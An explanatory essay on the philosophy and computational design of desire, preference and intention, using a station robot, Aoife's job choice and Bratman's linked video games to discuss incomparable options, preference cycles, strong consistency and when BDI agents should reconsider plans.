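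According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a rational agent desires a means more strongly the more it desires the end and the more useful the means appears to be. We can calculate this for the inspection using expected worth. If the station would certainly pass with a clean floor but only one time in three with a dirty one, cleaning adds two thirds to the chance of passing and is worth 2. If the station would pass even with a dirty floor, cleaning is worth nothing.

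The simplest remedy is to assign value only to what the agent wants for its own sake and to calculate the value of means from their effects. But people often want something both for itself and as a means. A father wants his daughter to do well for her own sake, and also because he would lose sleep if she did badly. A designer would have to separate the two parts of such a desire and count each once.

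Adding also fails when the worth of one state depends on whether another occurs. Suppose the sample will show whether the station's water is safe for plants. The result is less useful once the robot has watered the greenhouse, so B and C together might be worth 6 instead of 9. The best choice is then B and D. Satisfying two desires can also be worth more than the sum of their separate values. If visitors will tour the greenhouse only if the plants are fresh and the floor is clean, C and D together might be worth 10, which would make them the best pair.

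These interactions also complicate the calculation of risk, because we need to know how likely the states are to come about together as well as the probability of each. Suppose C and D each come about half the time, and are worth 4 and 3 separately but 10 together. If they succeed or fail independently, their expected worth is (10 + 4 + 3) / 4 = 4.25. If they always succeed or fail together, perhaps because they depend on the same power supply, it is 5. If their worths simply added up, it would be 3.5 in both cases.

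Decision theorists can in principle avoid both problems by assigning a utility to each whole outcome. This is practical for 16 outcomes but not for the more than a million that 20 desires produce. A designer could instead assign a worth to each desire and a correction to each pair, which requires only 210 numbers for 20 desires. But this method would miss anything that depends on three or more states together, just as a program that compares desires in pairs can miss a conflict among three.

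### When neither option is better

Aoife wants both the job in Italy and a life near her partner and friends, and she may be unable to measure the two on one scale. Suppose she judges neither option better. She would prefer the same job with a slightly higher salary, but she still would not judge it better than staying. As with the person undecided about having a child, this suggests that she does not regard the two original options as equally good. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

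One could object that Aoife is merely unsure which life is better. If there is a right answer and she doesn't know it, a small rise in salary would usually leave her just as unsure. This describes some hard choices well, and more information would help with those. The objection is less convincing if Aoife knows both cities and both jobs well and still has no view about how many evenings with friends a promotion is worth.

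Doyle and colleagues allow for such cases, because their logic does not require every pair of outcomes to be comparable. A designer who wants to keep numbers can use several utility functions and let the agent prefer one option to another only if it scores higher on all of them. Suppose one way of weighing Aoife's concerns gives the job 10 and staying 8, and another gives the job 7 and staying 9. The higher salary adds 0.1 to the job's score on both. The better-paid job then scores higher than the original one on both functions, but higher than staying on only the first.

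This kind of agent can still make mistakes over time. Aoife might turn down the better-paid job in order to stay, and later give up staying for the original job. Neither step is wrong if we consider it alone, but she ends up with something worse than she could have had. She could avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one she has already turned down. (Committing to one of the options would also settle the matter.)

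### When one agent's rankings form a circle

An agent may be able to rank its options on each consideration but not measure how much better one is than another. Suppose the robot has three hours left and can do only one of B, C and D. It ranks them by urgency, by benefit to the staff and by how little energy they use.

| Consideration | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | B, the sample | C, the greenhouse | D, the floor |
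| Benefit to staff | C, the greenhouse | D, the floor | B, the sample |
| Low energy use | D, the floor | B, the sample | C, the greenhouse |

The robot's preferences can form a cycle if it prefers whichever job wins on most considerations, though that rule seems reasonable. B beats C on urgency and energy, C beats D on urgency and benefit, and D beats B on benefit and energy. The robot therefore prefers B to C, C to D and D to B, so whichever job it chooses, it prefers another.

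If the agent compares only two jobs at a time and keeps the winner, its final choice depends on which pair it compares first. If it starts with B and C, it keeps B and then replaces it with D. If it starts with C and D, it keeps C and then replaces it with B. A programmer could make any of the three jobs win by changing the order of the comparisons. Awarding 2 points for first place and 1 for second does not settle the choice either, because every job gets 3 points.

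Condorcet discovered this problem for groups of voters, but the robot has it too, even though it is a single agent. In *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, Kavka (1991) describes the common assumption that the theory of individual rational choice is much less problematic than that of collective choice. The economists Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause examined the possibility that one person can have this problem by applying Kenneth Arrow's theorem about group decisions to a person who considers options from several points of view.

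The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains that the problem in Condorcet's paradox extends beyond majority voting. Suppose each consideration ranks three or more options, and we want a method that combines any set of such rankings into one overall ranking without circles. If every consideration favours one option over another, the overall ranking should too. How it ranks two options should depend only on how the considerations rank those two. No single consideration should always prevail. Arrow proved that no method meets all these conditions.

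An individual has better ways to avoid this problem than a group does. The robot could decide by urgency and use the other considerations only to break ties. This violates the last condition, but energy use, unlike a voter, has no right to be heard. The robot could also use more information than the rankings contain. For example, if the sample is far more urgent than the floor and uses only slightly more energy, a weighted sum would reflect the sizes of those differences. That requires a common scale for urgency and energy, which the robot may have but Aoife lacked.

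Circles may also appear when researchers infer preferences from behaviour. *Consensus with Oneself*, a laboratory study of repeated choices, notes that people often fluctuate dramatically between the same two options within a short time. Researchers often treat a person's most frequent choice as her true preference. This is a majority vote among her choices, so it could produce a circle even if she had a consistent ranking on each occasion.

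### Wanting a challenge for its own sake

The philosopher Derek Baker raises a different problem for theories that reduce desires to preferences. Like Marino, he argues that desires can conflict essentially, even when we want both things for their own sake. For example, a runner may want a challenge for its own sake and also want to avoid pain. A challenge necessarily involves some hardship, such as pain, so no possible world satisfies both desires.

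The runner's conflict differs from the one between Nora's desires that the floor be clean and that it not be clean, because the runner's desires seem ordinary and don't obviously contradict each other. It also differs from a conflict about means. Someone who endures a painful operation to save her life would gladly accept a painless cure, but the runner cannot accept a painless challenge, because the hardship is part of what she wants and not only a way to get it.

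This causes trouble if we try to infer her desires from her preferences. To find out whether she wants to avoid pain, other things being equal, we would compare outcomes that differ only in pain. But if she takes part in the challenge in both outcomes, both must include pain. Doyle and colleagues' logic has a related limit, because it treats two statements as equally desirable whenever one logically implies the other. It therefore cannot express a strict desire for a challenge over the hardship that the challenge implies.

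A decision theorist might reply that we can find her aversion to pain outside the race. She would rather spend a quiet day at home than be in pain at home, and she would rather run the race than do either. These preferences form a consistent ranking, much like the one Jackson used to explain his desire for wine. However, another runner could have the same ranking but dislike pain everywhere except in races. The two runners rank every outcome the same way but seem to want different things. The reply works only if we deny that difference or find another preference that reveals it.

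The decision theorist could instead deny that a challenge requires anything the runner wants to avoid. Perhaps she wants to do something difficult, and the pain is only a common side effect. This is plausible for some challenges. A chess player may want a game she could lose and also want to win it, and a close win satisfies both desires. But the reply does not cover someone who wants to test how well she can endure what she hates, because her aversion is part of what makes it a test.

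We could also add impossible outcomes to the ranking, such as a real challenge with no hardship. This worked for the scientist who wanted both Ann and Bo to be director, because we can make some sense of them sharing a job that only one person can hold. It is less clear what the runner would be ranking. If we describe a painless race to her, she may say it isn't what she wants.

It seems best for decision theorists to give up the claim that every fact about desire is a fact about preference, but still hold that the runner needs only a ranking of her options to decide what to do. She can enter the race or stay at home, and nobody can offer her a challenge without hardship. Donald Hubin makes a related point about single desires that are logically impossible to satisfy. No action is a means to satisfying such a desire, so once we correct the agent's false beliefs, the desire does not by itself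 count in favor of any action. The same would be true of a single desire for a challenge without hardship. But the runner can satisfy either of her separate desires, and both should influence her ranking.

This reply concedes part of the claim Baker doubts, that decision theory is a complete account of Humean rationality. On the Humean view, we use reason to work out how to pursue our desires, but our basic ends do not come from reason. The runner may be able to decide whether to enter from her preferences alone, but we cannot tell from them that she wanted to avoid the pain even while she was running. Her preferences therefore leave out one of the desires that her decision was supposed to serve.

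## What changes when a desire becomes an intention?

If the greenhouse pump is reliable, the robot does best to deliver the sample and water the greenhouse (B and C). Selecting these goals does not stop the robot from reconsidering the whole question a minute later, but committing to them does. Bratman (1987) lists three features of intentions that ordinary desires lack: they control conduct, they resist reconsideration, and they prompt further reasoning about means. Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, quotes this list and argues that we can explain these features without a third attitude besides belief and desire.

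In Bratman's example, he may want to go to the Tanner library at noon more than anything else and still be considering a concert. Even when noon comes, he may not regard the question as settled. If he intends to go, he stops weighing the concert unless he learns something new, and starts working out which bus to catch. His intention also filters out conflicting options, so he can turn down a lunch invitation for noon without comparing lunch with the library.

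An agent can expect a result of its action without intending it. Bratman describes a runner who intends to run a marathon and believes that this will wear down his sneakers. He intends to be at the track by nine, so he works out how to get there by then. He does not look for ways to wear down his sneakers, and if the race didn't wear them down, he would not go for another run to do so.

### Strong consistency

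Bratman calls an agent's intentions weakly consistent if they fit into a single plan that does not contradict itself. They are strongly consistent if they fit into a plan that the agent could carry out if all its beliefs are true. Suppose the robot intended to deliver both the parcel and the sample. Its intentions would be weakly consistent, since a robot with a bigger battery could do both. They would not be strongly consistent, because the robot believes that it has six hours and that the two jobs take seven.

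His argument for requiring strong consistency starts from what intentions are for:

1. We form intentions about the future largely to coordinate what we do at different times, and to coordinate with other people.
2. Intentions can do this well only if we can combine them into one plan.
3. A plan is a poor guide if we could not carry it out in the world as we believe it to be.
4. So, other things being equal, a rational agent's intentions are strongly consistent.

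If the robot intends both deliveries, it will tell a nurse to wait for the parcel and a technician to wait for the sample, and one of them will wait for a delivery that never comes. Wanting to make both does no such harm, because nobody plans around what the robot only wants. The same is true of Bratman's desires to play basketball and to finish his paper.

The demand does not require an agent to believe it will succeed. Some philosophers hold that nobody can intend to go to a concert without believing they will go. Bratman replies that he may intend to stop at a bookstore on his way home while knowing he tends to forget such things once he is on his bicycle. He believes neither that he will stop nor that he won't, but he still plans to stop.

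A weaker rule would require an agent to think success more likely than not. This causes trouble when the agent combines its intentions. Suppose the robot gives each of two jobs an independent 60 per cent chance of success. Each job passes the test, but the chance of completing both is only 36 per cent. The robot could rationally intend each job but not the pair, even though nothing prevents it from doing both. Bratman wants to keep the principle that an agent who rationally intends each of two things can rationally intend both. This principle is a form of agglomeration, which caused so much trouble for desires.

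### Settling a choice when neither option is better

Aoife can take a job in Italy or stay with her partner and friends, and she judges neither option to be better. If she waited until one seemed better, she might wait forever. By deciding to take the job, she settles the question and can start looking for a flat there.

Broome (2001), in *Are Intentions Reasons?*, argues that her decision to go does not give her a reason to go. Suppose you have no reason for or against doing something and you happen to decide to do it. If your intention were a reason, it would be the only one, so you would now be obliged to do what was optional a moment ago. Philosophers call this the bootstrapping objection.

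Cullity (2008), in *Decisions, Reasons and Rationality*, shows that the result is worse when the decision is a mistake. A doctor convinces me that a harmful drug will cure me, and I decide to take it. If deciding gave me a reason of some fixed strength, that reason would outweigh the harm of some milder drug. My false belief that I ought to take the milder drug would then become true just because I decided to take it.

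A decision can still change which reasons matter. In another of Cullity's examples, I could spend my holiday in Melbourne or Tasmania, neither is better, and going to both would be too inconvenient. At first I have sufficient reason to go to either. Once I decide on Tasmania, and provided that I will in fact go, I no longer have sufficient reason to go to Melbourne, even though my decision has added nothing to Tasmania's attractions. If you then offer me your spare maps, I should take the one of Tasmania.

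This explains why Aoife should look for a flat in Italy while her decision stands, but not why she should let it stand. Broome answers that rationality requires our attitudes to be consistent, and that such a requirement is not a reason. On this account, rationality requires a person to act on an intention she has not repudiated. Suppose Aoife accepts the job, never changes her mind, and lets the starting date pass because she still feels drawn to her life at home. She is at fault even if staying was just as good a choice. She could instead meet the requirement by deliberately reversing her decision, and she would need no new reason to reverse it.

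Broome therefore condemns drifting but allows switching. Switching can leave an agent worse off, as it would Aoife if she turned down the better-paid job and later took the original one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* discusses a similar case of Broome's, in which God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac on a mountain. We are to assume that obeying God and saving Isaac are incomparable. Abraham sets out, then turns back at the foot of the mountain. He would have done better to stay at home, because Isaac no longer trusts him.

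Bratman takes a stricter view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that agents are under rational pressure to stick to a plan as long as there is no problem with it, so an agent who takes plans seriously will not waver as Abraham does. Few of us would want Abraham to carry on up the mountain, but that may be because we don't believe that his two options are incomparable. If Aoife moved to Italy, moved back a month later and still thought neither life better, criticizing her for wavering would seem fairer.

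### Two linked video games

An agent can also pursue incompatible ends at once without wavering between them. Bratman imagines playing two difficult video games, one with each hand. In each he guides a missile towards a target, and hitting either one earns a reward. He knows the games are linked so that he cannot hit both. If he is about to hit both targets at the same moment, the machines shut down.

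It can still be sensible to play both games. Suppose he has an independent 30 per cent chance of hitting each target, and the machines always shut down when he would otherwise have hit both. He would win 30 per cent of the time by playing one game and 42 per cent of the time by playing both, because he would then win whenever he hit exactly one target. Under these assumptions, playing both is better for anyone who would hit each target less than half the time.

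Bratman uses the video game case against what he calls the Simple View, which says that doing something intentionally requires intending to do it. Suppose the player hits target 1 by aiming at it skilfully.

1. He hits target 1 intentionally.
2. If the Simple View is true, he intended to hit target 1.
3. He was trying just as hard to hit target 2, so he intended to hit that as well.
4. He knew he could not hit both, so his intentions were not strongly consistent and he was irrational.
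5. But he was not irrational, because playing both games was a reasonable strategy.
6. So the Simple View is false.

Bratman concludes that someone can try to hit each of two targets without intending to hit each. The person has to intend something, perhaps to try for each target or to hit one of the two, and may hit one of the targets intentionally in carrying out that intention. Similarly, Aoife could apply for a job in Italy and another in Spain, knowing she could take only one. She would be trying to get each job, but she would not yet sign a lease in either country.

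In the video games, the player hits target 1 intentionally, because he guides one hand by watching that target in particular and stops because he sees that he has hit it. A defender of the Simple View might say that he intentionally hit only one or the other of the two targets, which he could intend without inconsistency. That would be right if he had fired a single gun at two targets close together.

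Another reply is that the agent had good practical reasons to intend both hits, since that was his best way to win. Bratman answers that trying for both was enough. This answer depends on a difference between trying and intending, which one might doubt because both seem to involve aiming at the target in the same way. Bratman locates the difference in the rest of the agent's plans. If the agent intended to hit target 1, he would have to avoid intending anything he believed incompatible with hitting it. His actual attitude towards target 1 does not restrict him in this way.

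### Is inconsistency itself a fault?

We could instead argue for keeping the Simple View and giving up the demand for strong consistency. If it is reasonable to try for both targets, and trying for them involves intending to hit them, then reasonable people sometimes have intentions that they know they cannot all fulfil. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), Bratman finds an early version of the challenge to his norms in Hugh McCann's 1991 paper on settled objectives.

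Cullity draws a distinction that makes some of this dispute look verbal. An agent plans towards an end when it takes steps to bring the end about and coordinates them with its other ends. It plans from an end when it makes further plans that rely on the end coming about. Bratman's player plans towards hitting each target, but he would be foolish to plan from hitting either one, for example by promising someone the reward for target 1. Cullity leaves open whether an attitude has to play both roles to be an intention. If it does, the player intends neither hit. If planning towards an end is enough, he may intend both, and the consistency demand applies in full only to the ends that an agent plans from.

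A deeper doubt remains, which Bratman associates with later papers by Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny. Even if it is generally useful to keep our intentions consistent, it doesn't follow that a particular inconsistency is wrong when it causes no trouble. If the robot intended both deliveries for a few minutes and nobody had relied on either, it is hard to say what harm this would have done. Insisting on consistency anyway might just be a concern with what Kolodny calls "psychic tidiness".

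Bratman accepts that the usefulness of planning does not fully explain why the norms apply in each particular case. He now adds an argument from self-governance, which means guiding our thought and action by our own practical standpoint. A person's standpoint has to be coherent enough to make clear where she stands. If Aoife intended both to take the job and to stay, she would have no such standpoint on the question.

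*A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman 2017) extends the argument to changes of mind. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man who had to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. Suppose the man decides to stay, then decides to fight, and at no point thinks either option better. Each time, he acts on something he values, so he governs himself at each moment. But his choices are not connected as the parts of a plan would be, and Bratman concludes that the man governs himself less over time than if he had kept to his decision. A law student who drops criminal law for another specialism keeps some continuity because she is still carrying out her plan to get a degree.

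Bratman considers one explanation of why the connections found in plans matter to governing oneself, which is that plans have the function of connecting our choices. But he admits that a critic could describe this function differently and say that plans should connect our choices only while we think the reasons strongly favour them, which the young man never does. Bratman relies instead on a comparison with people who act together. If two people share a project, each intends it to succeed partly through the other's efforts, and their detailed plans have to fit together. Similarly, someone who spends this morning preparing for an interview counts on continuing this evening where she left off. The comparison is only partial, because this evening's actions cannot influence this morning's.

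This argument explains better than the argument from coordination why the young man's wavering might matter to him. It is less useful for an agent that does not care about governing itself, such as the robot. But the robot's designer still has to consider the nurse and the technician, so the original argument from coordination may be enough for artificial agents, except where an inconsistency does no harm.

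### Could desires and beliefs do the same work?

Sinhababu thinks that human intentions consist of desires in the right circumstances. On his account, a person intends that something be so if she meets three conditions:

- She wants it to be so.
- She believes that a certain situation will arise, and that behaving in a certain way in that situation would make what she wants more likely.
- If she believed that the situation had arisen, this desire and belief would move her to start behaving that way, with no further reasoning.

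To become an intention, a desire has to be strong enough to overcome any desires against acting. Intentions control conduct because desires motivate us, and they prompt reasoning about means because desires direct our attention. For example, a man may know everything he needs to work out how to enter his house without a key, but not put the facts together until he is locked out and wants to get in.

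Sinhababu divides resistance to reconsideration into two phenomena. The first is that we don't constantly reopen our decisions, which he thinks needs little explanation, since we don't constantly reopen our beliefs either. The second is that an intention usually keeps us from forming another that conflicts with it. He thinks this does need explaining, and he explains it by our beliefs about what we will do. Suppose that at eight in the morning Mike has no desire to go to the library, but believes that by noon he will intend to go and will go. He won't plan to be anywhere else at noon, even though he does not yet have the intention.

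The account also predicts when this protection fails. Tanya wants vodka and tequila about equally, and on her way to the bar she changes her mind several times, and her belief about what she will order changes each time. Susie has decided to leave Robert, knowing exactly how he will plead with her. When she sees and hears him, her desire for him grows stronger and she changes her mind, though she has learned nothing new. Sinhababu argues that stable intentions come from stable desires, and that Bratman's theory does not explain why some intentions are more stable than others.

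Bratman's bookstore example is a problem for this explanation. Bratman intends to stop at the bookstore but does not believe that he will, so Sinhababu cannot use that belief to explain why Bratman turns down an invitation to be somewhere else at the time. Sinhababu could reply that Bratman believes he will stop if he remembers, and plans for that possibility. This is plausible, but then a belief about what one will do is not always what rules out conflicting plans.

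The accounts also differ on the video games. The player wants to hit each target and believes that aiming at it makes a hit more likely, so by Sinhababu's conditions he intends both hits. He does not believe he will make either, so he has no contradictory beliefs. Sinhababu thinks inconsistent intentions are normally rare because they come with inconsistent beliefs, as when Tim intends to be at the cinema until eight and at a restaurant at seven. His account can therefore treat Tim's plans as odd and the player's as ordinary. It does not settle whether either is irrational, because he offers it as a description of human psychology, not a theory of rational action.

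Sinhababu accepts that we could build artificial agents whose intentions do not consist of desires and beliefs. Even if he is right that people's intentions do, Rao and Georgeff's argument about computing time still gives programmers a reason to store intentions separately.

### When the other desires should reopen the matter

The robot has committed to B and C, but it still wants the parcel at the clinic and a clean floor. It should not start deliberating again just because these desires persist, since it took them into account when it decided. They become relevant again when something the decision depended on changes. If the gardener waters the greenhouse, the robot has three hours to spare and can clean the floor. If the clinic calls to say that the parcel is urgent and its worth rises from 7 to 10, the robot should drop the other two jobs, which are worth 9 together. The call has to come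 within the first two hours, because after that the robot has too little time for the parcel.

Khan and Lespérance's agents switch to a higher-priority goal whenever one becomes achievable, which leaves little room for commitment. The 1988 design by Bratman, Israel and Pollack uses a filter to protect existing plans, but under specified conditions an incompatible option gets past the filter and the agent weighs it against the plan. The designer has to decide how sensitive to make this override.

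Reconsidering takes time. If the robot delivers the sample and then stops for ten minutes to think, it no longer has time to water the greenhouse, so it gets 5 instead of 9. With an extra half hour of battery life, it could pause three times and still water the greenhouse. A pause is worthwhile if things have changed. If the pump has broken, a robot that has time to spare and stops to check can clean the floor instead and get 8, while one that carries on without checking gets 5.

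David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested this trade-off in 1991 by simulating agents that differed in how often they reconsidered their plans. Agents that rarely reconsidered did well when their surroundings changed slowly, but those that reconsidered more often did better when changes came fast. No single degree of commitment is therefore best for every agent.

Once an agent does reconsider, it needs rules for changing its attitudes together. Grant, Kraus and colleagues (2010), in *Postulates for revising BDI structures*, propose some. In their model, an intention pairs an action with the state it is supposed to bring about. The agent assigns a value to each set of desires and a cost to each set of actions. It is rational if it meets these conditions:

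- Its beliefs are consistent.
- It believes that it can perform each action it intends.
- The states it intends to bring about are consistent with one another.
- It does not believe that any of those states already holds.
- No other set of intentions that meets these conditions has a greater benefit, meaning the value of the desires it would satisfy minus the cost of its actions.

The agent's desires do not have to be consistent. The third condition is also weaker than strong consistency, because it allows the robot to intend both the parcel and the sample. To rule that out, a designer could give the pair an infinite cost, as Grant and colleagues do for taking both a bus and a taxi to the same airport.

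When a belief changes, the agent keeps its desires and adopts a set of intentions with the greatest benefit. If several sets tie, it chooses one that keeps as many of its old intentions as possible and, if those tie too, one with the fewest intentions. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a man in Paris who wants to be in London, not to be hungry and to have a good meal. He intends to take a taxi to the airport, eat well there and fly. This satisfies desires worth 1,100 at a cost of 590, for a benefit of 510. Then his colleague in London promises him dinner at a fine restaurant. He can now take the bus and bring some food, which satisfies the same desires at a cost of 540. The benefit rises to 560, so he gives up the taxi and the airport meal but keeps the flight.

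He then remembers his son's birthday and wants a present to give him. He has no belief that he can buy one, so his intentions stay the same. When his wife asks him to buy a present at the airport, he comes to believe that he can and adds the intention, which raises the benefit to 580.

Commitment has only a small role in these postulates, since the agent keeps an old intention for its own sake only when two sets of intentions tie. The man in Paris would change his plans for a gain of 1 as readily as for a gain of 50. He would also have to find the best set again after every change in his beliefs. Grant and colleagues prove that even checking whether a set is the best belongs to a class of problems that no known method always solves quickly. A designer could avoid most of this work by applying the postulates only when the likely gain outweighs the effort of thinking again.
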